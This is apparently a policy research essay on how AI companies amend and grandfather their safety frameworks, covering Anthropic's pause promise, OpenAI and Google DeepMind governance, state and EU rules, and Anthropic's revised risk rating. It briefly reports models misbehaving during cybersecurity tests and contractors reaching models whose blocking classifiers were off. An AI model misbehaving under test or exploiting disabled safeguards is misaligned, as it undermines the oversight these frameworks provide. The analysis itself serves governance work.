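Whether to use a fixed or a moving baseline depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker chooses the one with the weakest safeguards. If one of the more careful companies withdraws its model, the attacker is unaffected. Suppose instead that each company has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a model it uses internally. The chance that at least one company loses control in a given year is 3.9%, and a pause by one company lowers it to 3.0%.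 The pause increases the overall risk only if it raises the risk at each of the other three companies from 1% to more than 1.33%.

The collective-action argument is therefore strongest for misuse. For loss of control, it also requires that Anthropic's safety research and influence substantially reduce the risk from its rivals. That may be true, but it would be very hard to measure, and a company has an obvious interest in believing it. Google DeepMind considers rivals' safeguards for misuse but not for its own models' possible misbehaviour, which fits this distinction better than a general exception does.

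Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change in a long post that Williams and Freund discuss. Karnofsky acknowledges that the version's biggest change is moving away from the implied promise to pause, and argues that sufficient regulation looks unlikely. He also stresses how much work the ASL-3 protections took. Another argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The public might then be misled about the risk.

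Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risk. They prefer the third, in part because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed.

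Their objections are still substantial. A promise to pause meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Publishing a report in which Anthropic admits an unacceptable risk but defends the release will not have the same effect. If the underlying problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should also push harder for regulation. Without giving up much, it could also have made more unconditional promises, such as to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals or to require board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

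They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. This is a serious possibility because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The evidence so far is mixed. Meta dropped "Stop" six weeks after version 3.0, though the timing alone doesn't show that it was following Anthropic. Ten days later, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds and raised its recommended security for several risks. OpenAI's partial pause in August contradicts the idea that no company will slow down alone, but it was short and followed a serious security breach.

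#### A limit that everyone shares

If all developers accepted the same limit, none would fall behind by respecting it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something like this in November, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain point until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would set the point partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders also called for shared safety standards.

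Perplexity as companies usually calculate it is unsuitable for a common limit because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens, the fragments it predicts one at a time. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 700 units. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average error, or log-perplexity, is 0.70. If the other uses 1,250 tokens, its average is 0.56. Only the second model would have crossed a limit of 0.68 by falling below it. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would remove this difference, provided that everyone used the same text and none of the models had trained on it.

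Until there is a common limit, a company can combine the two baselines. It could take rivals into account when choosing safeguards, but only while the total risk stays below a fixed ceiling, and publish how each release compares with both the riskiest rival and the starting level. In the example of the three developers, the first four releases would pass under a ceiling of 1.5 times the starting level. The fourth would be reported as 10% riskier than the riskiest rival and 46% above the starting level. The fifth, at 1.61 times the starting level, would fail, even though it too would be only 10% riskier than the riskiest rival.

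## Approving and publishing changes to an AI safety framework

A company that promises to keep risk below a fixed limit can raise the limit later, so the strength of the promise depends on the process for amending it. ISO puts most changes to a vote of national bodies, and USP puts most to a vote of a committee of experts. AI companies approve changes to their own frameworks, and outsiders may not see the new text until after it takes effect.

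### Who may change each company's framework

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The trust cannot veto changes, but it elects most of the board. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, by reviewers it approves, but not of a new threshold.

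OpenAI has two frameworks, with different procedures for changing them. For the Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and OpenAI's board may reverse the decision. For the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal obligations, OpenAI lists seven groups and officers who may propose updates, and its legal department runs the process. Two boards receive material updates "for oversight", wording that does not require their approval.

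Google DeepMind reveals the least about how it approves changes. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each updated version, but the company doesn't name them. A GovAI staff member objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the new governance section doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

| Framework | Who proposes changes | Who decides | Other checks | Deadline for publishing changes |
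|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Trust consulted | The effective date |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not specified | Chief executive or designee | Advisory group recommends, board may reverse | None given |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Seven named groups and officers | Not specified | Two boards oversee material updates | 30 days after a material update |
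| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Not specified | Not specified | Unnamed bodies review | None given |

None of these arrangements makes the approver clearly independent of the people whose work a threshold would delay. At OpenAI, the same person decides whether to release a model and whether to change the rule that would block its release. The Safety Advisory Group is a weak check because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it.

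Anthropic separates the roles better, since its board votes on changes. But the chief executive and the officer who propose a change also have the final say on most risk reports. The officer approves releases and interprets the policy too, and a new interpretation can make an amendment unnecessary. For example, one of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires that even greater acceleration "seems likely". If the officer started to read this as a 90% chance instead of a 60% chance, the condition would become harder to meet, and the board would not have voted on the change.

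The people who apply a threshold should help draft it, because they know best where the wording fails. If they have a stake in the release date, giving the deciding vote to someone who does not would be a sufficient safeguard. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. The reviewers can confirm that the board voted on an amendment, but their task does not include judging whether it was justified.

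The process also depends on having enough staff to maintain the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. The head of preparedness is among those who may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, but that right is of little use without a team to notice when a threshold is out of date.

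### What the law requires

*California SB 53* (2025) requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company may review its framework and change nothing, although the law firm ZwillGen (2025) summarises the yearly duty as an obligation to update it. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In the SaferAI study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues note that a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

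New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, including the yearly review and the 30-day rule. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU Code of Practice is stricter about records. Companies that sign it must attach a changelog to every update, material or not, with a version number, a date, and an account of how and why the framework changed. They must also assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, has weakened materially. Google DeepMind has copied this condition for an earlier assessment almost word for word. Companies must give the European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, access to an update within five business days of confirming it. They need to publish only a summary,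 and only where publication helps to manage the risk.

None of the three sets of rules requires a company to publish a change before relying on it. Suppose a company loosens a threshold on Monday 1 March 2027 and, two days later, releases a model that would have crossed the old threshold.

| Rule | Who must have the new text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | The public | 1 March |
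| EU Code of Practice | The European AI Office | 8 March |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The public | 31 March |

Only Anthropic's rule would make the change public before the release, and even Anthropic could publish the new threshold and release the model on the same day. The legal deadlines ensure that outsiders eventually learn of a change, but they don't give anyone time to object.

### Gaps in the rules

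#### What counts as material

California's law does not define "material modification", so the company makes the initial decision about whether a change qualifies. A company could mislabel a change, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it narrowed its security standard and called the change minor. The verdict-flip rule would be a workable definition, making a change material if it would reverse the verdict on any plausible model.

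Even that definition would miss changes made outside the framework. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the company may update the threshold. This can be justified, for example if the test turned out to be too easy. But the framework gives no numbers for these thresholds, so moving one doesn't change the published text or create a clear duty to tell the public.

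Companies can also announce rules without putting them in a framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that the company introduced after the breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. If the system raises a highest-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is more specific than most commitments in the Preparedness Framework, but until OpenAI adds it to one of its frameworks, the company can drop it without a changelog entry.

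#### Which document the law covers

OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law, and Anthropic also handles its legal obligations in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. An amendment to that policy or to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore changes a legal duty only if it also affects the company's legal document. OpenAI could loosen a threshold in the Preparedness Framework and argue that the 30-day rule did not apply.

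The GovAI reviewer thinks this separation was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision to keep a single framework. One advantage of separate documents is that a company may be willing to promise more than the law requires if it can't be fined for falling short. But readers have to check two texts, and the more ambitious one is easier to weaken.

#### Changing a rule just before breaking it

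A company must comply with its current framework, but SB 53 does not stop it from changing that framework the day before a release. The company must publish a justification for the change, which will draw scrutiny from journalists and rivals, but only after the release.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is a useful precedent. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. On 18 August 2026, it announced that the framework would have to evolve. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity, using the existing threshold. If OpenAI had rewritten the threshold first, outsiders could not have known whether Astra would have crossed the old one. The new version could still reduce what a Critical designation requires, now that the company knows how burdensome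 the designation is. OpenAI says it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops, and they would be most useful if they saw the draft before it took effect.

#### Whether fines encourage vagueness

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks penalises precise promises more than vague ones. In 2024, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. If a company made the same promise in its legal framework today, a three-day delay could count as a violation, while a promise to test models "regularly" would carry almost no risk of one.

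The strength of this effect is hard to judge. Stelling and colleagues found vague commitments throughout the industry, but they studied frameworks written before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The fines are therefore unlikely to have caused much of that vagueness, although they may discourage companies from fixing it. The maximum fine is also small, at no more than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue for each violation.

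OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework suggests that companies make specific commitments where the law sets specific requirements. Its deadlines of 30 days for publishing changes and 12 months for assessments match those in law. For harmful manipulation, where the law lets the company set the thresholds, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and gives no measurable limit. Legislators could therefore make frameworks clearer by specifying more of their contents. They could also reserve the largest fines for hiding a change or a missed commitment, so that a company has less to fear from admitting a three-day delay.

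#### Enforcement so far

No public case seems to have tested a company's revision of its own rules. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under California's law, so companies can't yet know how strictly a court would read their promises. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

### How the frameworks score

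Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 judgments with a quotation and an explanation. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best performer on every criterion. It was 51% overall.

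| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The gap is largest for governance, which includes decision-making, audits and transparency. This is encouraging because a company can copy a rival's approval process without waiting for better science. Most had not done so. Only Anthropic documented a role similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Copying would not help much in risk analysis, where the best practices add up to only 28%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it will tolerate. This matters for amendments because outsiders can compare a new threshold with a stated tolerance.

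The study also found that some companies had weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues argue that, without a changelog and reasons for the changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment. A changelog solves this problem only if its entries describe what each change does.

OpenAI's April 2025 changelog shows how an entry can give the reason for a change and still leave its effect unclear. Four of its 12 entries begin with "Clarify", including one on OpenAI's "focus on marginal risk". That entry covers the clause that lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival's release. Fortune (2025) reported the clause as a change of policy and noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk.

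In another entry, OpenAI explains that it removed the term "medium" because the term played no operational part in its work. Yet the old limit on releases had depended on that term. Under the new rule, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI had a fair reason for changing its method, since it thought that rerunning capability tests on the protected model was the wrong way to judge safeguards. But it did not state in any entry that the release limit itself had changed. Fortune reported that experts were divided over the revision and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

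The SaferAI scores have several limitations:

- They measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.
- Scoring requires subjective judgment. This probably inflates the peer ceiling, because picking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion also picks out the scores that were too generous.
- The criteria come from a framework that some of the same researchers helped to write. Another organisation might weight audits or risk tolerances differently.
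- The comparison with nuclear power and aviation is demanding. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field.
- Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised their frameworks since the study, so their scores no longer describe the current versions.

These problems make small differences between companies unreliable. They matter less for the finding about missing explanations, because anyone can check it by comparing two versions of a framework with the changelog.

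### A model change record

A company could avoid most of these problems by publishing a short record for each substantive edit. The example below records an edit that loosens the invented programming standard from earlier sections, which is the kind of edit that needs the most justification.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0.0 becomes 2.0.0 (substantive, loosens the standard) |
| Old text | "A model needs safeguards if it solves at least 50% of the tasks." |
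| New text | "A model needs safeguards if it solves at least 55% of the tasks." |
| Reason | The old limit catches models that can't carry out the attack in the risk claim |
| Evidence | Model A (51%) and Model B (53%) each attempted a simulated attack 30 times, and all 60 attempts failed |
| Verdicts that would flip | Models A and B would no longer need safeguards |
| Proposed by | Head of evaluations |
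| Approved by | Board, five votes to two |
| Dissent | Sixty failures are too few, because a determined attacker could keep trying |
| Response to dissent | Testers will make 240 more attempts before the change takes effect, and a single success will cancel it |
| Effective date | 1 July 2027, after public comments from 1 March to 30 May. Model B keeps its old verdict because its planned release prompted the proposal |

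The dissent in this example identifies a real weakness. If 60 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 5%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). If all 300 attempts fail, the upper limit drops to about 1%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 tries drops to 18%. The board might still consider 18% too high, but readers of the record could see what risk it had accepted.

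Anthropic's and OpenAI's changelogs include reasons for many changes, but not lists of the verdicts that would change or objections from staff. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, and a similar channel for objections to a proposed change would supply the record's dissent entry, which need not name the objectors. If the evidence includes dangerous details, the company can redact them as Anthropic does in its risk reports, where it marks each redaction and tries to explain it briefly. Smaller developers could add the record to the sample framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the EU Code and released for anyone to copy.

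The old text should also stay online in full, because a changelog contains only what its writer chose to mention. Google DeepMind lists all four versions of its framework on a public page. Anthropic promises to keep old versions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its goals for improving safeguards, at the same address as the current one. The company has also said it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it missed that goal, and its risk reports must cover changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals. Readers can therefore compare a missed goal with its replacement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the thresholds, but the company promises only to keep the current version of that document online and log the differences.

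## Deciding what happens to past approvals and results

When a new version of a standard takes effect, some models in use will have passed only the old one. Letting an old approval stand is called *grandfathering*. It is one of five options, each with a working example.

| Option | Main argument for it | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the approval stand | Developers can rely on a verdict | An outdated verdict may last indefinitely | Heparin made before October 2009 |
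| Let it stand until a date | People get time to comply | The model may go out of use before the date | ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, EU AI Act |
| Restrict it to existing uses | Nobody has to replace a working system at once | Existing uses can grow | FIPS 140-2 certificates |
| Retest | The verdict reflects the new version | Slow, expensive and sometimes impossible | FIPS 140-3 validation |
| Re-rate on new evidence | Corrects a verdict that rested on a mistake | Reopens settled decisions | Anthropic's February 2026 risk rating |

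Whether an old verdict can stand depends mostly on why the standard changed. If the drafters replaced the tests but kept the meaning of the limit, the old verdicts can stand. If they tightened the limit because of new evidence about the risk, an old pass is not enough for a model that people still use. If a fact behind an old verdict was false, the verdict needs correcting even if the standard hasn't changed.

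### Medicines already on the shelf

USP's General Notices, the rules common to all its monographs, require a medicine to meet the standard from production until its expiry date. A stricter limit can therefore apply to stock already in pharmacies. A new limit usually takes effect six months after publication, which gives manufacturers time to sell some of that stock or test it against the new limit.

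FDA was more lenient when the heparin unit changed in October 2009, and suggested that pharmacies use up their old vials. This was reasonable because the old vials were as safe as before, and discarding them could have caused a shortage. Baxter had to recall the contaminated heparin of 2008 because the test results had been misleading, whereas in 2009 only the unit and the limits had changed.

A vial's expiry date also limits how long an old approval can matter, but AI models don't have one. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. So if an amendment is pending when a developer wants to release an open-weight model, it makes sense to require the model to pass under both the current and amended versions of the standard.

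### Approvals that end on a date

ISO's management standards have long transition periods with fixed end dates. The new edition of ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, came out on 25 October 2022. IAF (2023), the forum that coordinated the bodies supervising certifiers, set a 36-month transition period. According to *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) from INAB, Ireland's accreditation board, certifiers had to start using the new edition for all new certificates and renewals by 30 April 2024, and to move their remaining clients by 31 October 2025. NSAI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Transition Policy* states that certificates to the old edition expired after that date, and that each organisation needed a transition audit to get a new one.

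The April 2024 cut-off, halfway through the transition, stopped new applicants from being certified to the old edition. An organisation certified to it just before then could use its certificate for only 18 months. Without the cut-off, organisations could have kept choosing the old requirements until the last week of the transition.

ISO 9001 is following the same pattern. NSF, a certification company, gave 16 September 2026 as the publication date of the new edition. DNV, another certifier, reports that certificates to the 2015 edition will stop being valid on 30 September 2029, after a three-year transition.

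The rules for certifiers can also change during a transition. IAF gave certifiers until 31 March 2026 to adopt a new standard for auditing information security, five months after their clients' deadline for moving to the new ISO/IEC 27001. Some clients may therefore have made the move under the old auditing rules. Changing the scaffold or grader mid-transition could have a similar effect in AI testing, so a certificate should identify both the testing procedure and the version of the standard.

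The EU AI Act takes the same approach to AI models. Its obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but not this deadline. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers of older models need not retrain them to undo past actions where that is impossible. They also need not recover information about training data if it no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to find, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

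### How a transition can exempt a model for life

A three-year transition works for ISO because organisations usually last longer than their certificates. A company certified in 2022 probably still existed when auditors returned in 2025. AI models go out of use much faster. Claude Opus 4.6 was a current model in February 2026, and Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August risk report already mentions Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

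Suppose an AI standard copied the ISO/IEC 27001 timetable for an amendment in January 2027, and developers replaced each model after 12 months. Developers could get new models approved under the old version until July 2028. The last of those models would go out of use in July 2029, six months before the final deadline of January 2030. No model approved under the old version would ever have to be retested, including those released in the 18 months after the amendment.

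Shorter transitions catch more of the older models. If release dates are spread evenly and each model is in use for 12 months, the results are:

| Length of transition | Share of models in use at the start that are still in use at the end |
|---|---|
| 36 months | None |
| 12 months | None |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 75% |
| 1 month | 92% |

The EU's two-year allowance has this weakness. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so its deadline falls more than two years after its release. By November 2026 there were at least six newer Opus models. The allowance still matters for models that stay in use longer, and for open-weight models that companies build into their products. But the most important date for the most capable models is 2 August 2025, after which every new model had to comply from its release.

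For an AI safety standard, the cut-off for new approvals matters more than the deadline for old ones. New models should have to meet the new version from its effective date, since their developers will have seen the text during the comment period. For models already in use, a three-month deadline is a reasonable starting point. Many developers could comply in that time because they can often add monitoring or a filter without retraining the model, whereas an organisation certified to an ISO standard may have to reorganise its departments.

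There is good reason to exempt an older model from new requirements if it is far below the new limit, but not if it exceeds that limit. Businesses build and test products on a particular model, and a new filter can break those products by blocking harmless requests. Older models are also usually less capable than their replacements, so exempting them may add little risk. But a model that can help a novice make a weapon is still dangerous, even if a newer model could help more.

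### Keeping old approvals for existing uses only

FIPS 140-2 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. Accredited laboratories test each module, and a joint American and Canadian programme issues the certificates. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* sets out the transition to the successor standard, FIPS 140-3. The programme began accepting modules for testing under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020. From April 2022, it accepted FIPS 140-2 reports only if they did not extend the life of a certificate. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, published that day, describes the move as taking effect on schedule.

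NIST's *Validated Modules* distinguishes "historical" modules from "revoked" ones. Federal agencies should not put a historical module in new systems, but they may keep using it in an existing system if they judge the risk acceptable for that particular use. Once NIST revokes a certificate, nobody can cite it to show compliance, and agencies must stop using the module.

NIST also limits its approvals, called validations, to five years under a policy that took effect in February 2017. The certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic module, for example, expires on 12 November 2031. Because holders know from the start when their approvals will end, drafters don't have to argue about each old one. Five years would be far too long for an AI model, but six or 12 months would work.

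An approval can also end early because of something it depends on. If one module relies on another, the first moves to the historical list when the second does, even if its own expiry date is later. AI standards could apply the same rule to safeguards. If a model passed only because a particular filter was in place, its approval should lapse when the filter's approval does.

The restriction is harder to apply to AI models. A government agency can list the systems that contain a module, but a customer with access to an AI model can start using it for something new at any time. A standard would have to define an existing use by the features that affect the risk, such as which tools the model can operate, how long it can run without supervision and who has access. For example, a model approved for answering questions could stay in a chat product, but its developer could not connect it to a company's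 servers until the model passed the new version of the standard. The restriction would do less to prevent misuse, because an attacker may already be a customer.

### Retesting and its limits

Retesting gives the clearest answer, but testers may not be able to keep up. According to FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, 285 cryptographic modules were under review for FIPS 140-3 in July 2026 and 234 were in laboratory testing. Only 614 had completed the process. At the average rate since September 2020, clearing the queue would take almost five years. It should take less time than that, because NIST reports that two-year interim approvals have greatly sped up its work.

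Individual modules can also wait a long time. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) traces the case of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. OpenSSL released version 3.5, with algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, in April 2025. Its validated module received a certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. At the 2026 growth rate of METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about 39-fold in that time.

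A queue like this can force a choice between an outdated approval and none. If a cloud company's module becomes historical before its replacement has a certificate, FedRAMP lets the company switch to a different module that already has a certificate, keep the old module, or adopt the replacement early. For either of the last two options, the company must record the risk as an open vulnerability. Adopting the replacement early is awkward because NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as no protection, even if the new module is better than the old one.

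AI developers could face the same choice when a newer model has stronger safeguards but no verdict yet. A standard could let a developer switch to the newer model if the developer either shows that it is no more capable in the relevant area or applies the safeguards that a failed test would require. Otherwise, a rule meant to retire outdated approvals would give people a reason to keep using the older model.

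Testing every old model is also slow. At METR's pace of one to two weeks per model, retesting the 19 models left on its old suite one at a time would take 19 to 38 weeks. Some of them are also no longer available. Testers should therefore start with models that are still in use and close to the limit. A converted score can help them choose, since a model is a lower priority if its whole margin of error lies on one side of the new limit.

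#### When better elicitation raises an old score

A retest can also show that testers underestimated a model. In an earlier example, a model scored 45% with a budget of 1 million tokens per task and 52% with 5 million, above the 50% limit. Testers first need to rerun the old procedure to confirm that the larger budget caused the rise.

The next step is to ask what an attacker could have done at the time of the original test. If anyone could have paid for 5 million tokens per task, the original verdict was wrong from the start, and the record should show that the model needed safeguards from its release. If the higher score instead comes from a scaffold invented a year later, the original verdict was right at the time, and safeguards became necessary only when the scaffold appeared. The model needs safeguards now in both cases, but only the first gives a reason to check other old verdicts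 for the same mistake.

#### Retesting until a model passes

Developers may also ask for a retest in the hope of a luckier result. Suppose safeguards are required at a score of 50% or higher, a model's true score is 52%, and a single run has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The model then has a 28% chance of scoring below 50% in any one run. If its developer can run the test three times and keep the lowest score, the chance of avoiding the safeguards rises to 63% (1 − 0.72³).

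When models are retested, the standard can fix the number of runs in advance and average all of them, including those from the original test if the procedure is unchanged. It should also require retests of models that narrowly passed, not just those whose developers complained. If only failed models are retested, random errors that favour developers will stay on the record while errors that hurt them gradually disappear.

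### Anthropic's revised February rating

An approval can turn out to be wrong even if the standard and the model stay the same. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from chemical and biological weapons had been "low" in February, rather than "very low" as it had assessed then. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, specifies that the change concerns non-novel weapons, which people already know how to make.

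The reason was a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. Since May 2025, the company had used programs called blocking classifiers on its most capable models to screen conversations and stop those that could help someone build a biological weapon. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models for Anthropic. According to Constantin, about 50,000 people had access to models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so the usual reviews could not have found the problem.

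Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them, for example testing models for dangerous behaviour.

To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

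| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate attempts to test the model's limits (red-teaming) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful applications. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

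The sample of red-teaming transcripts is the weakest part of this review. If staff read a random 30 of the 378 transcripts and found nothing, up to 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. Most red-teamers were presumably doing their jobs, but Anthropic identified a red-teaming role as a way for an attacker to get in, so the other 348 transcripts were worth reading too.

#### A correction to the evidence

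Anthropic revised its rating from "very low" to "low" because its evidence was wrong, without changing what "very low" means. In February the company assumed that its safeguards covered the relevant traffic, and it did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its report. Applying the same rule to the corrected facts gives "low". If Anthropic had kept the February evidence and redefined "very low" to exclude risks of that size, the published rating would have changed in the same way, but the cause would have been a change of criterion.

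The same August report contains both kinds of change, as well as a new rating for a later date:

| Subject | Earlier position | Position in August | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from non-novel weapons in February | Very low | Low | Corrected evidence |
| Risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low in February | Low in July | New assessment |
| Threshold for novel weapons | Model can "significantly help" | Model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | New criterion |

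Anthropic raised the misalignment rating after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The new rating applies to the models Anthropic had in July and does not by itself imply that the February rating was mistaken.

However, outsiders can't fully confirm that the criterion stayed the same. Mowshowitz doubts that a strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". Without one, a company could become more cautious about what it calls "very low" and sincerely believe that the evidence had changed its rating. Giving each level an approximate range, such as a range for the annual probability of a catastrophe, would let readers repeat the February assessment with the corrected facts.

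Anthropic found no harm in the traffic itself, and made the revision partly because discovering a gap that had lasted 11 months made the company think other, similar gaps were more likely. This inference is sensible and should also apply to any other rating that relied on the same classifiers or logs.

Evidence from after a verdict needs more care. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which was exposed without blocking classifiers for about two weeks. This incident can count towards the February rating only to the extent that the flaw already existed in February, because an assessment should not be faulted for failing to predict later events.

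An approval should also state the conditions it covers. OpenSSL's certificate applies to one exact version of its module. Other companies can reuse the certificate under their own names if they leave the module unchanged, but they must make a separate submission to add a new tested operating environment. If Anthropic's approvals had covered only platforms where someone had confirmed that the classifiers were running, the contractor platforms would have needed their own check before May 2025.

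### Labelling results that can't be rerun

A withdrawn model no longer needs an approval, but people may still use its results. Researchers include them in trend analyses, and developers may argue that a new model is safe because it is no more capable than one that passed. A mistake in the old verdict can then carry over to the new model. Labels on old results can prevent this only if they state what is wrong with each result and which uses are still acceptable.

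NIST's "historical" label is a useful model, but it doesn't distinguish certificates that are merely more than five years old from those for modules that fail a specific newer requirement. As an example of the second case, FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) reports that many modules moved to the historical list on 1 July 2022, after NIST revised its requirements for how two parties agree on a secret key.

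The wording of certificates can also be misleading. On each historical certificate, NIST advises agencies not to include the module "in new procurements", but elsewhere it supports buying historical modules for existing systems. An agency that needs a spare part could reasonably conclude from the certificate that it isn't allowed to buy one.

An AI evaluation standard could use five labels:

| Label | When it applies | What the result can support |
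|---|---|---|
| Current | Testers used the version now in force | Any decision under the standard |
| Historical | The standard has changed and nobody has rerun the test | Existing uses, until a stated date |
| Converted | Someone estimated the new score from the old one | Trends, and choosing which models to retest first |
| Corrected | Someone found an error in the evidence and reassessed the verdict | Whatever the corrected verdict allows |
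| Revoked | The evidence can't support any verdict | Nothing |

A few rules would make these labels reliable:

- The original verdict stays visible next to any new one, with both dates. If Anthropic had simply replaced "very low" with "low" in the February report, nobody could have learned from the mistake.
- The entry gives the version, the testing conditions and the reason why nobody can rerun the test. "The developer withdrew the model" and "we could not afford it" call for different responses.
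- A converted score keeps its margin of error and never appears as if testers had measured it.
- If the result is close enough to the limit that the new version could reverse it, the label mentions this. For a model still in use, the developer then applies the safeguards until someone can settle the question.
- Whoever changes a label also checks which other approvals relied on that result.

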